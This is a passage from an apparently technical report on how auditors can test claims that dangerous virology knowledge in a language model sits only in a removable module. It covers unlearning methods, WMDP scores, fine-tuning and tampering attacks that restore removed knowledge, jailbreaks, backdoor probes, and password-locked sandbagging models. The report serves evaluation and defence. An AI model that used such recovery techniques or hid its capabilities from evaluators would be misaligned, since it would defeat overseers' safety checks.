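The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second keeps most of *z* at or near zero. Researchers call the entries *features* and label each one by looking at the text that activates it. This can help an auditor find concepts that nobody thought to look for. But the dictionary depends on the random numbers at the start of training, and according to Barez and colleagues, two runs on the same data often share fewer than half their features. Features can also miss cases they appear to cover. A feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already encodes its first letter. A virology feature could miss a particular virus in the same way, and a developer who deleted the feature would leave the concept of that virus in the model.

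### The hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a tiny fraction of a model's neurons, which they named H-neurons, predict when the model will hallucinate (state something the facts don't support) and influence whether it does. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the claim on two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B.

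The researchers asked a model each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They measured how much each of the model's 348,160 neurons contributed to its layer's output while the model answered. They then trained a classifier to predict hallucination from these contributions, using an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the classifier's weights to exactly zero. The neurons with nonzero weights were the H-neurons, and there were between two and nine of them, depending on the model and the questions.

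Detection held up. The team scored it by the chance that the classifier ranks a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a correct one, where 0.5 is guessing. On Gemma 3, the score was 0.81 for the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, 0.97 for biomedical questions (BioASQ) and 0.63 for questions that people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). Cavus and colleagues then applied five diagnostics, which they propose as a minimum standard for any claim that a few neurons are the site of a behaviour:

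| Diagnostic | What would raise doubt | Result on Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for unselected neurons that rise and fall with the selected ones | More than about 30% have such a partner (correlation above 0.7) | 19 of 22 do |
| Resample the training examples and select again | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Refit with a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons | Fewer than half the selected neurons rank at the top again | 0–25% do |
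| Silence the neurons, and compare with random ones from the same layers | The random neurons matter as much | Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 2.4 points, against 1.4 for random neurons |
| Repeat the search on other questions and another model | Almost no neurons in common | TriviaQA and BioASQ share four; no neuron appears for all three sets of questions |

Overlap here means the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one, so two lists of ten that share six have an overlap of 0.43.

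The top three results probably have one cause. Suppose five neurons always rise and fall together. Any one of them predicts hallucination about as well as all five, and the penalty increases with each extra neuron, so the classifier keeps one and drops the rest. Which one it keeps depends on chance variation in the data. The published list would then contain only some of the neurons that predict hallucination. The classifiers' performance on unfamiliar questions fits this explanation. The one trained on NQ-Open scored 0.81 on BioASQ, even though the searches on those two sets of questions had selected no neurons in common.

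The intervention is the weakest part of the case for H-neurons. Silencing them lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. This drop was statistically significant, but the test compared the silenced model with the untouched one, and the drop was only about one point larger than when random neurons were silenced. The result is also odd, because silencing neurons that cause hallucination should make a model more accurate. Doubling their activity lowered accuracy slightly too. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether the intervention hurt the model's general abilities, and they call that check the most important follow-up.

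Still, the search found a real signal, since three neurons appeared in both Gemma 3's list for TriviaQA and MedGemma's list for BioASQ, far more than expected by chance. A location can predict a behaviour, and even influence it slightly, without being the only place involved in it. A developer who reported only the detection scores and the effect of silencing the neurons would be giving evidence that the location is involved, but no evidence that other locations aren't.

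### Where a fact sits and where to edit it

Researchers had already run into this problem with single facts. In *causal tracing*, one way to locate a fact, the researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", scrambles the name so that the model no longer answers "French", and then restores the original activations piece by piece. The researcher treats the layer that does most to bring the answer back as the fact's location. ROME, an editing method from 2022, rewrites the parameters at such a layer. Its edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the fact had been stored there.

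Hase and colleagues tested that inference in 2023. *LACUNA* reports that they found no causal relation between an edit's success and whether it targets the parameters the search picked out. So an edit that works at some layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found much the same with GPT-J in *Capability Localization*. ROME edits the model's fifth layer, but editing other layers worked about as well. They also phrased each of 1,000 facts in five ways and checked whether each of three search methods found the same location for every phrasing. The overlap between phrasings was 37.3% for the method that looks for neurons, 32.7% for the one that looks for layers, and 7.2% for the one that looks for chains of connected parts. Silencing the neurons found for a fact made the right answer less likely in 72.4% of cases, while silencing the same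 number of random neurons did so in 82.6%.

Huang and colleagues' failure with three methods on one model is too little evidence for their conclusion that individual knowledge cannot be localised, since a better method might succeed. *LACUNA* tests searching more fairly because the right answer is known. Its team planted personal details of invented people in chosen parameters of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then ran leading unlearning methods on them. The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which parameters they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method that was given the true location erased the details and withstood the attacks. The test is harsh, though, because the team scattered the details of each group of people over a random 5% of the eligible parameters, a pattern that ordinary training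 is unlikely to produce.

Huang and colleagues are more hopeful about whole subjects, such as virology. They averaged each neuron's importance over many examples of one type of task, then repeated the search on a separate half of the examples. For school maths problems, the two searches of one Llama 2 model returned lists of neurons that overlapped by 96.4%. But the neurons were not specific to maths. About 42% of them also turned up in a search based on film reviews, and erasing the maths neurons cut the model's score at judging whether reviews were favourable by 37 points. Erasing them could not lower the maths score, which was already about zero. A search can therefore return nearly the same neurons every time without isolating the subject.

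### Is clean erasure possible at all?

Damage like this might reflect a poor search, or it might be unavoidable. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, argue that it is unavoidable in general. They start from an earlier result that multiplying the activations by a suitable matrix and adding a constant can remove everything a linear probe could use to read a concept. A more complex probe might still recover the concept, so they require more thorough removal.

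Let *v* be the activations and *z* a label for the concept, and suppose the two are statistically dependent. An eraser is any function *r* that makes r(v) fully independent of *z*, so that no reader of any kind can recover the concept. The damage is the average squared distance that the eraser moves the activations:

J(r) = E‖r(v) − v‖²

They prove that the least damaging eraser replaces every activation with the overall average *μ*, which also destroys all the useful information. The theorem assumes that the activations have finite variance, that the concept falls into distinct categories and that erasure must be perfect. It also counts any change to the activations as damage, whether or not the model performs worse.

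The proof has a gap, however, and the theorem is false as stated. The proof requires the average of (r(v) − μ)·(v − μ) to be zero, which it derives by treating r(v) as a constant once *z* is fixed. But independence only means that r(v) has the same distribution whatever *z* is. For a counterexample, let v = (a, b), where *a* is 1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text, equally often, and *b* varies independently and holds something useful. The eraser r(a, b) = (0, b) removes the concept completely and keeps *b*. Its damage is 1, while the damage from using the average is 1 plus the variance of *b*.

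The example works because the concept has its own dimension, which Sparse Concept Anchoring tries to arrange during training. In an ordinary model, harmful and harmless concepts may be tangled together. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this when linear interventions failed against many jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). But the concept they studied was the harmfulness of a request, and knowledge of a subject may behave differently.

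*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) measures how much the tangling adds to the harm unlearning does to other subjects. The team trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. They varied the share of training steps that used selective gradient masking, from none to all, to separate biology from everything else to different degrees. They left the biology module in place, applied three standard unlearning methods to every model, and compared the models at the point where unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4. Under two of the methods, the harm to other subjects was about four times as large in the ordinarily trained model as in the best-separated ones. Under the third it was 1.3 times as large, which is within the margin of error. The team acknowledges that masking may have changed more than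 the tangling. Even so, a developer who tries to cut biology out of an ordinary model should expect to lose more of everything else than one who planned for its removal during training.

### A steadier way to read neurons

Part of the instability above comes from careless measurement, and better measurement can reduce it. Wilam's method, the calibrated concept profile, reads neurons directly without training a probe or an autoencoder. For the Python "for" loop, it compares prompts that contain such loops with prompts that use the word "for" in another way, such as in a comment. A third set of prompts, made of ordinary code, shows each neuron's usual activation level and spread. A neuron's score is its average activation on the loops minus its average on the other uses, divided by its usual spread. Wilam generates the prompts at random, varying the surrounding code as it varies in real programs,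 then repeats the measurement with new prompts to see how much the scores change.

The scores barely changed. Across 188 Python constructs in a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, the two sets of scores had a median cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means an identical pattern. Wilam calls the top-scoring 5% of neurons for a construct its carriers. For the "for" loop, the two lists of carriers overlapped by 87%, compared with 5% for random lists.

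The carriers also affect the model's output. Wilam set them to zero and measured the loss at places where Python's grammar determines the next token. For 14 of the 16 constructs tested, this raised the loss more than zeroing the same number of random neurons. The median difference in loss was 0.40, which means the correct token got about a third less probability. This is much stronger evidence of presence than the one-point margin for the H-neurons.

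But the location is very loose. A single construct has 7,373 carriers, spread across all 24 layers, and many of them serve other constructs too. The "for" of a loop and the "for" of a list comprehension, a compact way of building lists, share only about a quarter of their carriers. The result therefore depends on exactly how one defines the concept, and concepts in virology are much harder to define than those in Python's grammar. The result also depends on what counts as a neuron's usual behaviour. With coarser definitions of that behaviour, the typical list of carriers overlapped the original by 73–87%.

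A found location can also guide a permanent deletion. Barez and colleagues' method, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder to find a concept's features and then edits the parameters that write those features into the activations. They report that it reduces accuracy on the concept to near chance with little harm to general abilities. But a low score straight after an edit is not enough to establish exclusivity, as the recovery of the models treated with RMU showed.

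### Which parts of the claim survive

A search can support the claim that a subject is present in a location if deleting that location hurts the model's performance on the subject clearly more than deleting random neurons does, and more than it hurts performance on other subjects. The maths neurons failed the second comparison.

Exclusivity needs a separate test, because the searches described here look for places where a concept appears and cannot show that it is absent everywhere else. The developer could delete the neurons it found and retrain the rest of the model, as with module V. The claim could pass this test, but the duplicate routes that Hochman and colleagues found in ordinary models make that less likely. With no location fixed in advance, the developer can also search many places and report the best one.

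It is no easier to show that the locations cover every dangerous concept. Probes and concept profiles only find concepts that somebody has already named. Autoencoders can find others, but a different run may find different ones.

Persistence is the hardest part of the claim to support without repeating the search. Early in training, the typical profile in Wilam's model moved 8.6 times as far between checkpoints only 1,000 steps apart as redrawing the prompts moved it. Later in training, it moved 3.6 times as far. Barez and colleagues report that the parts of a model that carry out a task can change while the ability stays the same, and that a probe fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another. A routine update could therefore make the developer's list out of date even if the model answers virology questions as well as before. Training can also make internal readings misleading.

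For identity, it makes no difference how the developer found the place, because auditors face the same checks either way.

A developer who has only a location found after training could make the weaker claim that readings taken there give useful warning. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe that almost perfectly detected when a model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave, although the probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Such a warning system needs only one reliable location, so it can work even if the model holds the same information elsewhere.

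## Which tests would show that the knowledge is there and nowhere else?

An auditor who can edit a model's parameters has six main tests to choose from, and none of them covers the whole claim.

| Test | Part of the claim it bears on | Result that would support the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the module and measure | Presence, and a first check on exclusivity | The score on the subject falls to that of an ignorant model, and other scores hold |
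| Delete random parts of equal size | Presence | The score hardly moves |
| Put the module back | Presence | The score returns |
| Compare with a filtered model | Exclusivity | The two models score alike |
| Retrain on dangerous text, within a stated budget | Exclusivity and persistence | The model relearns no faster than a filtered one |
| Check whether the module is active when the model uses the knowledge | Presence, and persistence once the model is in service | The module is busy on the subject and idle elsewhere |

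None of the six tests helps establish identity. They help establish coverage only for the topics in their questions, so a perfect result on virology leaves anthrax untested.

Jin and colleagues have published results for four of the six tests on their method, REX, which makes it a good worked example. They had no filtered model to compare with, and they fine-tuned on ordinary instructions rather than dangerous text.

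### How REX moves knowledge into removable experts

REX came out of the Shanghai AI Laboratory in October 2026. It moves biology knowledge out of a finished model's old experts and into new ones. The router in each layer scores the experts for every token, and the layer adds up the outputs of the K that score highest (eight in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2):

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_K E_K(x)

The weights *g* come from the router's scores and add up to 1.

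The team counted how often each expert ran on a collection of biology papers and on general web text. In every layer, they copied the eight experts with the largest difference between the two counts, and these copies are the module. They kept the originals at reduced strength (half, for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 on biology). At full strength, the originals would have kept competing with the copies for biology text, and setting them to zero would have badly damaged the model's general ability.

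Training then continued on both collections. Among the experts, biology text could change only the new ones, and general text only the old ones. On general text, the team also set the new experts' router scores to minus infinity before the selection, so only the old experts could be selected. Both kinds of text could change the routers, and the rest of the model stayed frozen.

Two extra losses steered the routers. Let *z* be the average share of routing weight that goes to the new experts. For these two models on biology, the *mass loss* is proportional to

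max(0, 0.75 − z) on biology text, and max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

It vanishes once the new experts take at least 75% of the weight on biology and at most 2% elsewhere. The *rank loss* applies only to general text. If *s* is the score of the last old expert to make the selection and *h* is the best score of any new expert, the rank loss is the average over tokens of

max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

This keeps the new experts clear of the cut-off, because an expert that only just makes the selection still runs, however small its weight.

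The team then deleted the new experts and suppressed what was left with RMU, which changed only the remaining experts in three early layers.

In four of the six runs, including Qwen3.5 on biology, the new experts had a learning rate of zero during the move, so they were copies of old experts with a little random noise added. The originals are still in the public model, at reduced strength and with whatever changes the later training made. An auditor could also turn the originals back up to full strength and measure again.

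### What a WMDP score measures

The biology scores come from WMDP-Bio, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They aimed to test for dangerous knowledge without publishing any. They worked out how an attacker might use a model, and academics and technical consultants then wrote four-choice questions on material that is a precursor to the hazardous knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to build and had 4,157 questions, though the conference version has 3,668.

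Li and colleagues tested whether harmless questions can stand in for harmful ones by using 122 biosecurity questions they had held back as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The inference from low scores is fair for an unedited model but much less safe after unlearning, as the REX results will show.

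Random guessing scores 25%, so the raw drop in score understates a removal. Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)/4, and the share of its knowledge that a removal takes away works out as

share removed = (original score − new score) ÷ (original score − 25)

Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% originally and 32.4% after deletion and cleanup, so the share removed is 50.8 ÷ 58.2, or 87%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the released version scored 42.8%, which lowers the share to 40.4 ÷ 58.2, or 69%.

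Real models don't guess at random, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so they made two cleaner versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and presents each option separately, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Their filtered models scored 34–37% on the first version and 24–27% on the second. This suggests that 25% is the right baseline for a model without the knowledge only when the options aren't shown together.

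These percentages depend a good deal on the choice of floor. If Qwen3.5 without the knowledge would score 35%, the 69% above becomes 84%, and the 87% becomes 105%, meaning the cleaned model did worse than missing knowledge can explain. The 35% is only an illustration, since it comes from smaller models on a different selection of questions. But a score close to 25% on the standard test should make an auditor suspect that the cleanup has disrupted how the model handles biology questions, which is easier to undo than a real loss of knowledge. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects, produced lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid its effect.

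*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods and likewise concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates their success, because it ignores what the model writes when it answers freely. But scores on free answers can depend on the length allowed. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-4B scored 19.5 on a maths test when it had 192 tokens for its answer and 78.0 when it had 768. If deleting a module made a model more long-winded, a tight length limit would make it look as if the model had lost knowledge. The auditor therefore needs to set the same generous limit before and after the deletion.

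### Deleting the named experts, and deleting others

These are the WMDP-Bio scores for two of the three models, with the share of above-chance accuracy removed at each stage:

| State of the model | Qwen3.5 | Share removed | Intern-S2 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | – | 83.4 | – |
| After the move, new experts in place | 81.8 | 2% | 79.4 | 7% |
| Random old experts deleted instead | not tested | – | 78.9 | 8% |
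| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 35% | 64.3 | 33% |
| New experts deleted, rest cleaned with RMU | 32.4 | 87% | 29.6 | 92% |
| Cleaned, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then deleted again | 42.8 | 69% | 55.0 | 49% |
| Cleaned, fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0 | 35% | 64.6 | 32% |
| Original cleaned with RMU, nothing moved | 41.6 | 71% | 33.3 | 86% |
| Original cleaned with RMU, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 8% | 81.0 | 4% |

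On Intern-S2, the team repeated the random deletion of eight old experts per layer with five different draws, and the scores stayed between 77.9% and 80.1%. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, was almost the same after deleting random experts (82.4%) as after deleting the new ones (82.3%). So the new experts did hold biology knowledge.

The random control is weaker than it looks because it matches the number of parameters but not how much the model uses them. Eight random experts out of 264 receive only about 3% of the routing weight on average, while the new experts receive roughly two-thirds or more of it on biology text. Deleting any experts used that heavily might disrupt the model. A fairer control would delete the old experts that the model uses most on biology text.

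The claim that the knowledge is nowhere else fails at this stage, because the model still scored 64.3% after the deletion, well above even the 46% it could get by always picking the longest answer. It kept about two-thirds of its original above-chance accuracy. The third model, Gemma 4, fell only from 76.2% to 70.2% and kept 84% of its above-chance accuracy.

Better training might narrow the gap, but the variations the team tried made little difference. With gradient masking alone, Intern-S2 scored 68.4% after deletion. Leaving out the routing losses gave 70.2%, and leaving out the mask on general text gave 65.9%. Gradient masking controls where new learning goes but doesn't erase knowledge already in the old experts. REX relies on that knowledge fading as the old experts train on general text.

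RMU caused the drop from 64.3% to 29.6%. When the team ran the same cleanup on the original Intern-S2, without moving or deleting anything, the score fell to 33.3%, so the work with experts made a difference of less than four points immediately after cleaning. Its benefit appeared only after fine-tuning, when the model that had merely been cleaned recovered to 81.0% and the one that had also lost its new experts reached 64.6%. That gap of 16.4 points is close to the 15.1 points that deletion had originally removed. For Qwen3.5, the gap was 15.8 points and deletion had removed 18.9. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the new experts were the only source of 15 to 19 points, or roughly a quarter to a third of each model's above-chance score, and that the rest of the model could supply the remainder.

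The cybersecurity results look better. Deleting the new experts lowered Qwen3.5's score only to 43.2%, from 57.6% for the original model, but after the cleanup and fine-tuning the released version scored 27.3%, barely above guessing. However, the version the team fine-tuned without its new experts recovered to 35.9%.

### Putting the experts back

Reattaching the new experts to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score by 48.4 points, to 80.8%, whereas removing them before the cleanup had lowered the score by only 18.9 points. If biology knowledge were only in the new experts, the two figures should be about equal. The difference suggests that before the cleanup the old experts could achieve most of the score without the new ones.

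Jin and colleagues take the 48.4-point rise as a sign that the knowledge is stored in the new experts. Some of it surely is, but part of the rise may come from how text is routed. For Qwen3.5, the cleanup changed only the experts in layers 7 to 9. The new experts are in the same layers, and the router sends most biology text to them. Putting them back therefore lets biology text bypass the damaged experts, so the undamaged old experts in later layers can contribute again.

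The Intern-S2 results are more direct evidence that the rest of the model mattered. The model scored 64.3% with the new experts removed and the rest, including the old experts, left alone. That is slightly higher than the 61.9% it scored with the new experts restored and the rest cleaned.

The cleanest version of this test would attach the module to a model that had never learned the subject. An auditor usually can't use a separately trained model for this, because a module works on the activations of the model it was trained with and would work poorly with another's. LoRA adapters on a filtered model meet the condition automatically. GRAM meets it only partly, because its core learns from some of the virology text.

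### Checking that the experts are in use

A module might contain knowledge that the model seldom uses. Jin and colleagues therefore measured the share of routing weight that went to the new experts on samples of biology, cybersecurity and general text. Across the three models, the share on biology text rose from 17–27% before the move to 65–76% after it. On cybersecurity text, it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. The highest share on general text was 20.2%, in Intern-S2, which is ten times the ceiling that the mass loss was meant to enforce.

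These figures are weak evidence for the claim. The mass loss rewards the router for sending biology text to the new experts whatever they contain, so a high share is partly just a result of that training. The measurements also used text from the training collections, and the model may route exam questions differently. And deleting the new experts left most of the score intact, even though most of the biology text was routed to them.

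In a more useful version, the auditor would record routing while the model answers WMDP questions, then compare the questions it gets right with the ones it gets wrong. If the model often answers correctly while the new experts are nearly idle, the knowledge must be coming from somewhere else. GRAM has no learned router, so the auditor would measure the size of the module's output instead. After deployment, the same readings could show whether the module is running for a user who shouldn't have access to it, but not whether the rest of the model contains the knowledge.

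### Comparing with a model that never learned the subject

Deleting the module can't by itself show that the knowledge is nowhere else, because nobody knows in advance how an ignorant model of that size and general ability would score. A model trained on data with the dangerous material filtered out provides that baseline. If the model with its module deleted scores like the filtered model in several test formats, and relearns the material as quickly as the filtered model learns it, then whatever knowledge remains is what general training would have taught it anyway.

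Comparing how an unlearned model and a filtered model respond to harmless fine-tuning reveals more than comparing their scores, because a model unlearned with RMU can score lower than a filtered one while its knowledge remains recoverable. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on text that contains none of the removed material often restores that material in an unlearned model, but ideally should not do so in a model retrained without it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models met this ideal when fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and their WMDP scores stayed where they were over 12,000 steps.

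REX has no such control. Filtering Qwen3.5 would mean retraining it from scratch without biology, and only its developer has the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls such retraining the gold standard but says it is computationally infeasible for modern language models. A large developer could afford it once, but a second full training run would cancel much of the saving that makes a removable module attractive.

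The auditor could instead use less compute by training two small models with the same code and labels, one with a module and one with filtered data, and comparing them. Roland and colleagues' results at seven model sizes give some reason to think small pairs are informative. But Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues say in a post about the work that they have not checked whether the trends continue at the scale of the largest models. The auditor would also have to confirm that the large model had the same training as its small counterpart.

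### Retraining with a stated budget

The main reason to retrain a model during an audit is that prompting finds too little. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, took the open model Llama 3 8B, applied eight unlearning methods to its biology knowledge and attacked the results in eleven ways. Five attacks worked through the prompt. The other six altered the model's activations or parameters. These are the WMDP-Bio scores for four of the methods, where the original model scored 70%:

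| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who tested only with prompts would have approved Representation Rerouting, the method that best balanced removing knowledge with preserving general ability. Fine-tuning undid the leading methods within 16 steps. Only Tamper Attack Resistance withstood it, but that method had left the model barely able to write fluently.

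Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning usually recovered more knowledge than the best prompt attack. An auditor can therefore use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might recover, even for a model that stays on a company's servers. This finding comes from one base model and five kinds of prompt attack, and a cleverer prompt might recover more than fine-tuning does. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in the attacks' success, so an auditor should learn more from a handful of very different attacks than from dozens of similar ones.

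#### What the budget should contain

"The model resisted fine-tuning" means very little without saying how much fine-tuning was tried, and published tests differ enormously. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses five passes through 50 documents, or about 60 steps, with an upper limit of 500. The attack is deliberately small and is used to rank methods under identical conditions. The paper acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens per subject, and O'Brien and colleagues went up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

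The number of tokens alone doesn't define an attacker's budget. Jin and colleagues used 250 million, nearly as many as O'Brien and colleagues, but in batches so large that the model took only 500 steps. A usable budget therefore has to specify the text, the number of tokens and steps, the learning rate, which parameters may change and how many settings the attacker may try. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and measurements in one toolkit, so auditors would not each have to invent their own.

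O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large attack budget in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can easily run a few thousand more. They expect good text to be the scarcer resource. Their attack used 24,453 documents that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to gather. If they are right, the amount and quality of expert text measure an attack's strength better than computing time does. They also tried 80,000 of the documents their own filter had caught, and the models learned less from these than from the WMDP papers.

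#### Teaching the model what the test is looking for

A large retraining budget creates the opposite problem. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, point out that some retraining tests add so much new information that they teach the model the knowledge they are supposed to detect. They recommend adding as little information as possible. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for telling apart training that brings out what a model already knows and training that teaches it something new.

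The risk is real here because the WMDP questions came from the same papers that the attackers use for retraining. An auditor can reduce it by retraining on some virology facts and testing on others that the text doesn't contain. The filtered model takes care of much of what is left: if both models receive the same text, anything the text teaches should help both. The result can then be a single ratio:

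tokens the model without its module needs to reach a chosen score ÷ tokens the filtered model needs to reach it

A ratio near 1 supports exclusivity, and one well below 1 counts against it. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the ratio was about 1.1 for selective masking and 0.15 for RMU, compared with the model filtered for biology only. The auditor should also compare the early parts of the two curves, because the masked model in that experiment relearned faster at first and then slowed down.

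Training on harmless text is the other way to avoid teaching the model the knowledge being tested for. Jin and colleagues left the life-science material out of their instruction data, so the cleaned Qwen3.5's rise to 63.0% must have come almost entirely from knowledge already in the model. This test takes few resources and needs no dangerous text. It does not replace retraining on the subject itself, since Pal found that methods differ in which of the two kinds of training they withstand.

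#### Which REX figure applies to a public model

Jin and colleagues present 42.8% as evidence that the removal survives fine-tuning. The matching figure for Intern-S2 is 55.0%. Both come from fine-tuning with the new experts attached, which is a sensible way for a developer to prepare a model for release. But someone who downloads the model doesn't have the new experts and can't fine-tune it that way.

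For someone who fine-tunes the public version, the closest figures are those for training without the new experts, 63.0% for Qwen3.5 and 64.6% for Intern-S2. They aren't exact predictions, because they come from an earlier stage of the models than the final release, but they are more relevant to whether a claim about open weights would still be true after fine-tuning. That training used harmless text, and retraining on virology papers would probably bring back more of the knowledge.

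### Why no number of failed attacks proves exclusivity

One successful attack can refute the claim that a model can't supply virology without its module, but failed attacks can't prove it because there are always others to try. Che and colleagues note that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ of them. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a lower limit on the worst the model can do.

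Statistics can turn a run of failures into a bound. Suppose an auditor draws questions at random, and each has the same probability *p* of getting a dangerous answer, independently of the others. The probability that *n* questions in a row all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small p, p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

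By the *rule of three*, an auditor whose 300 attempts all fail can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a user who tries 1,000 questions can still expect ten dangerous answers. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a success.

The bound also applies only to the kind of trial the auditor ran. Three hundred random virology questions in English give no bound for questions in Chinese, for conversations that build up over twenty turns, or for a fine-tuned model. If the 300 trials are rewordings of one question, they aren't independent, and they may all fail for the same reason. Attackers also improve on whatever partly worked instead of drawing questions at random.

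Repetition matters too, because a prompt that doesn't work on one try may work on the next. A prompt that works 2% of the time has a 90% chance of not working five times in a row. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found that a few tries per prompt can miss a substantial risk on particular prompts even when the average failure rate looks stable. The paper's remedy is to predict which prompts are most likely to have an undiscovered failure and spend the remaining tries on them, up to 150 per prompt in its main experiment.

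Such sampling can't reveal some hidden knowledge. A developer can train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, and an auditor who doesn't know the password could ask questions for years without finding what the model knows. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can reveal this knowledge because it changes the model, so the condition that kept the knowledge hidden may no longer work. In earlier experiments it reviews, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often unlocked such models.

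If fine-tuning does not recover the knowledge, the model may have lost it, or it may have had training that makes recovery hard. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own, and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes test models with an extra training stage that makes them more resistant to fine-tuning attacks. The put-back test doesn't distinguish lost knowledge from hard-to-recover knowledge either, since the knowledge would return in both cases.

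A developer can honestly claim only that named testers, using a stated amount of text and computing power, extracted no more virology from the model without its virology module than from a model trained on filtered data. This claim is narrower than "nowhere else", but an auditor can confirm it, and a later tester with more text or computing power can try to extract more.

### Knowledge that the user supplies or the model works out

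A model can pass all six tests and still help with something dangerous, because a user can give it the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP collection. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert and trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did poorly on the questions alone, but they did well, much like the unfiltered model, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

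Circuit breaking did better on this one point, since filtered models that also had it resisted answering even when given the passage. But every defence the team tried failed when they combined fine-tuning with the passage. An auditor who wants to know how much a model without its module could help an attacker should therefore test it both alone and with a search tool and a folder of papers. The filtered model and the full model should get the same tools. If all three do equally well, removing the module adds little safety against an attacker who has those papers.

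A harder case is a model that can work out the missing facts from general biology, without any papers. A reader asked about this under a post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, wondering whether GRAM would remain useful once models can learn continually and re-derive whatever they lack. The reply was that the same question arises for data filtering, and that both would still help. If a user fed a model huge amounts of virology to get it to derive instructions for a weapon, the developer of a closed model could monitor the incoming text and step in before the instructions appeared. A model that has to process millions of tokens of virology first also needs more computing power than one that already contains that knowledge.

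It is fair to compare the model without its module to a filtered model, but the comparison can't rule out that the model will re-derive the knowledge. If both models can re-derive the same virology, the auditor will find no difference between them and no sign of a second stored copy. The claim that the knowledge is only in the module would then pass the test, even though the model could still supply the knowledge without the module, which is what matters to the public.

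The rest of the reply depends on who runs the model. Monitoring works only while the developer controls the servers, because nobody can watch what people do with downloaded parameters. The argument about cost applies to open models, but reading a few million tokens costs far less than training a model, so the expense may not deter a determined group. The reply also assumes that the user has to provide the virology. If a model could derive it from school biology and careful reasoning, the prompt would contain very little for a monitor to notice. WMDP mostly tests recall of facts, so it would be a poor test of this ability.

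## How could a false claim pass an audit, and how often do auditors catch one?

The developer of module V could be wrong about it without lying. Running a few convenient tests, liking the results and stopping there would be enough. A dishonest developer could also steer the auditors towards the places where the claim is true. Either way, a weak audit could pass a false claim for any of these reasons:

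| How the claim misleads | Part that fails | Counter-check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer defines the dangerous subject too narrowly | Coverage | The auditor writes a separate list of dangers, including neighbouring subjects |
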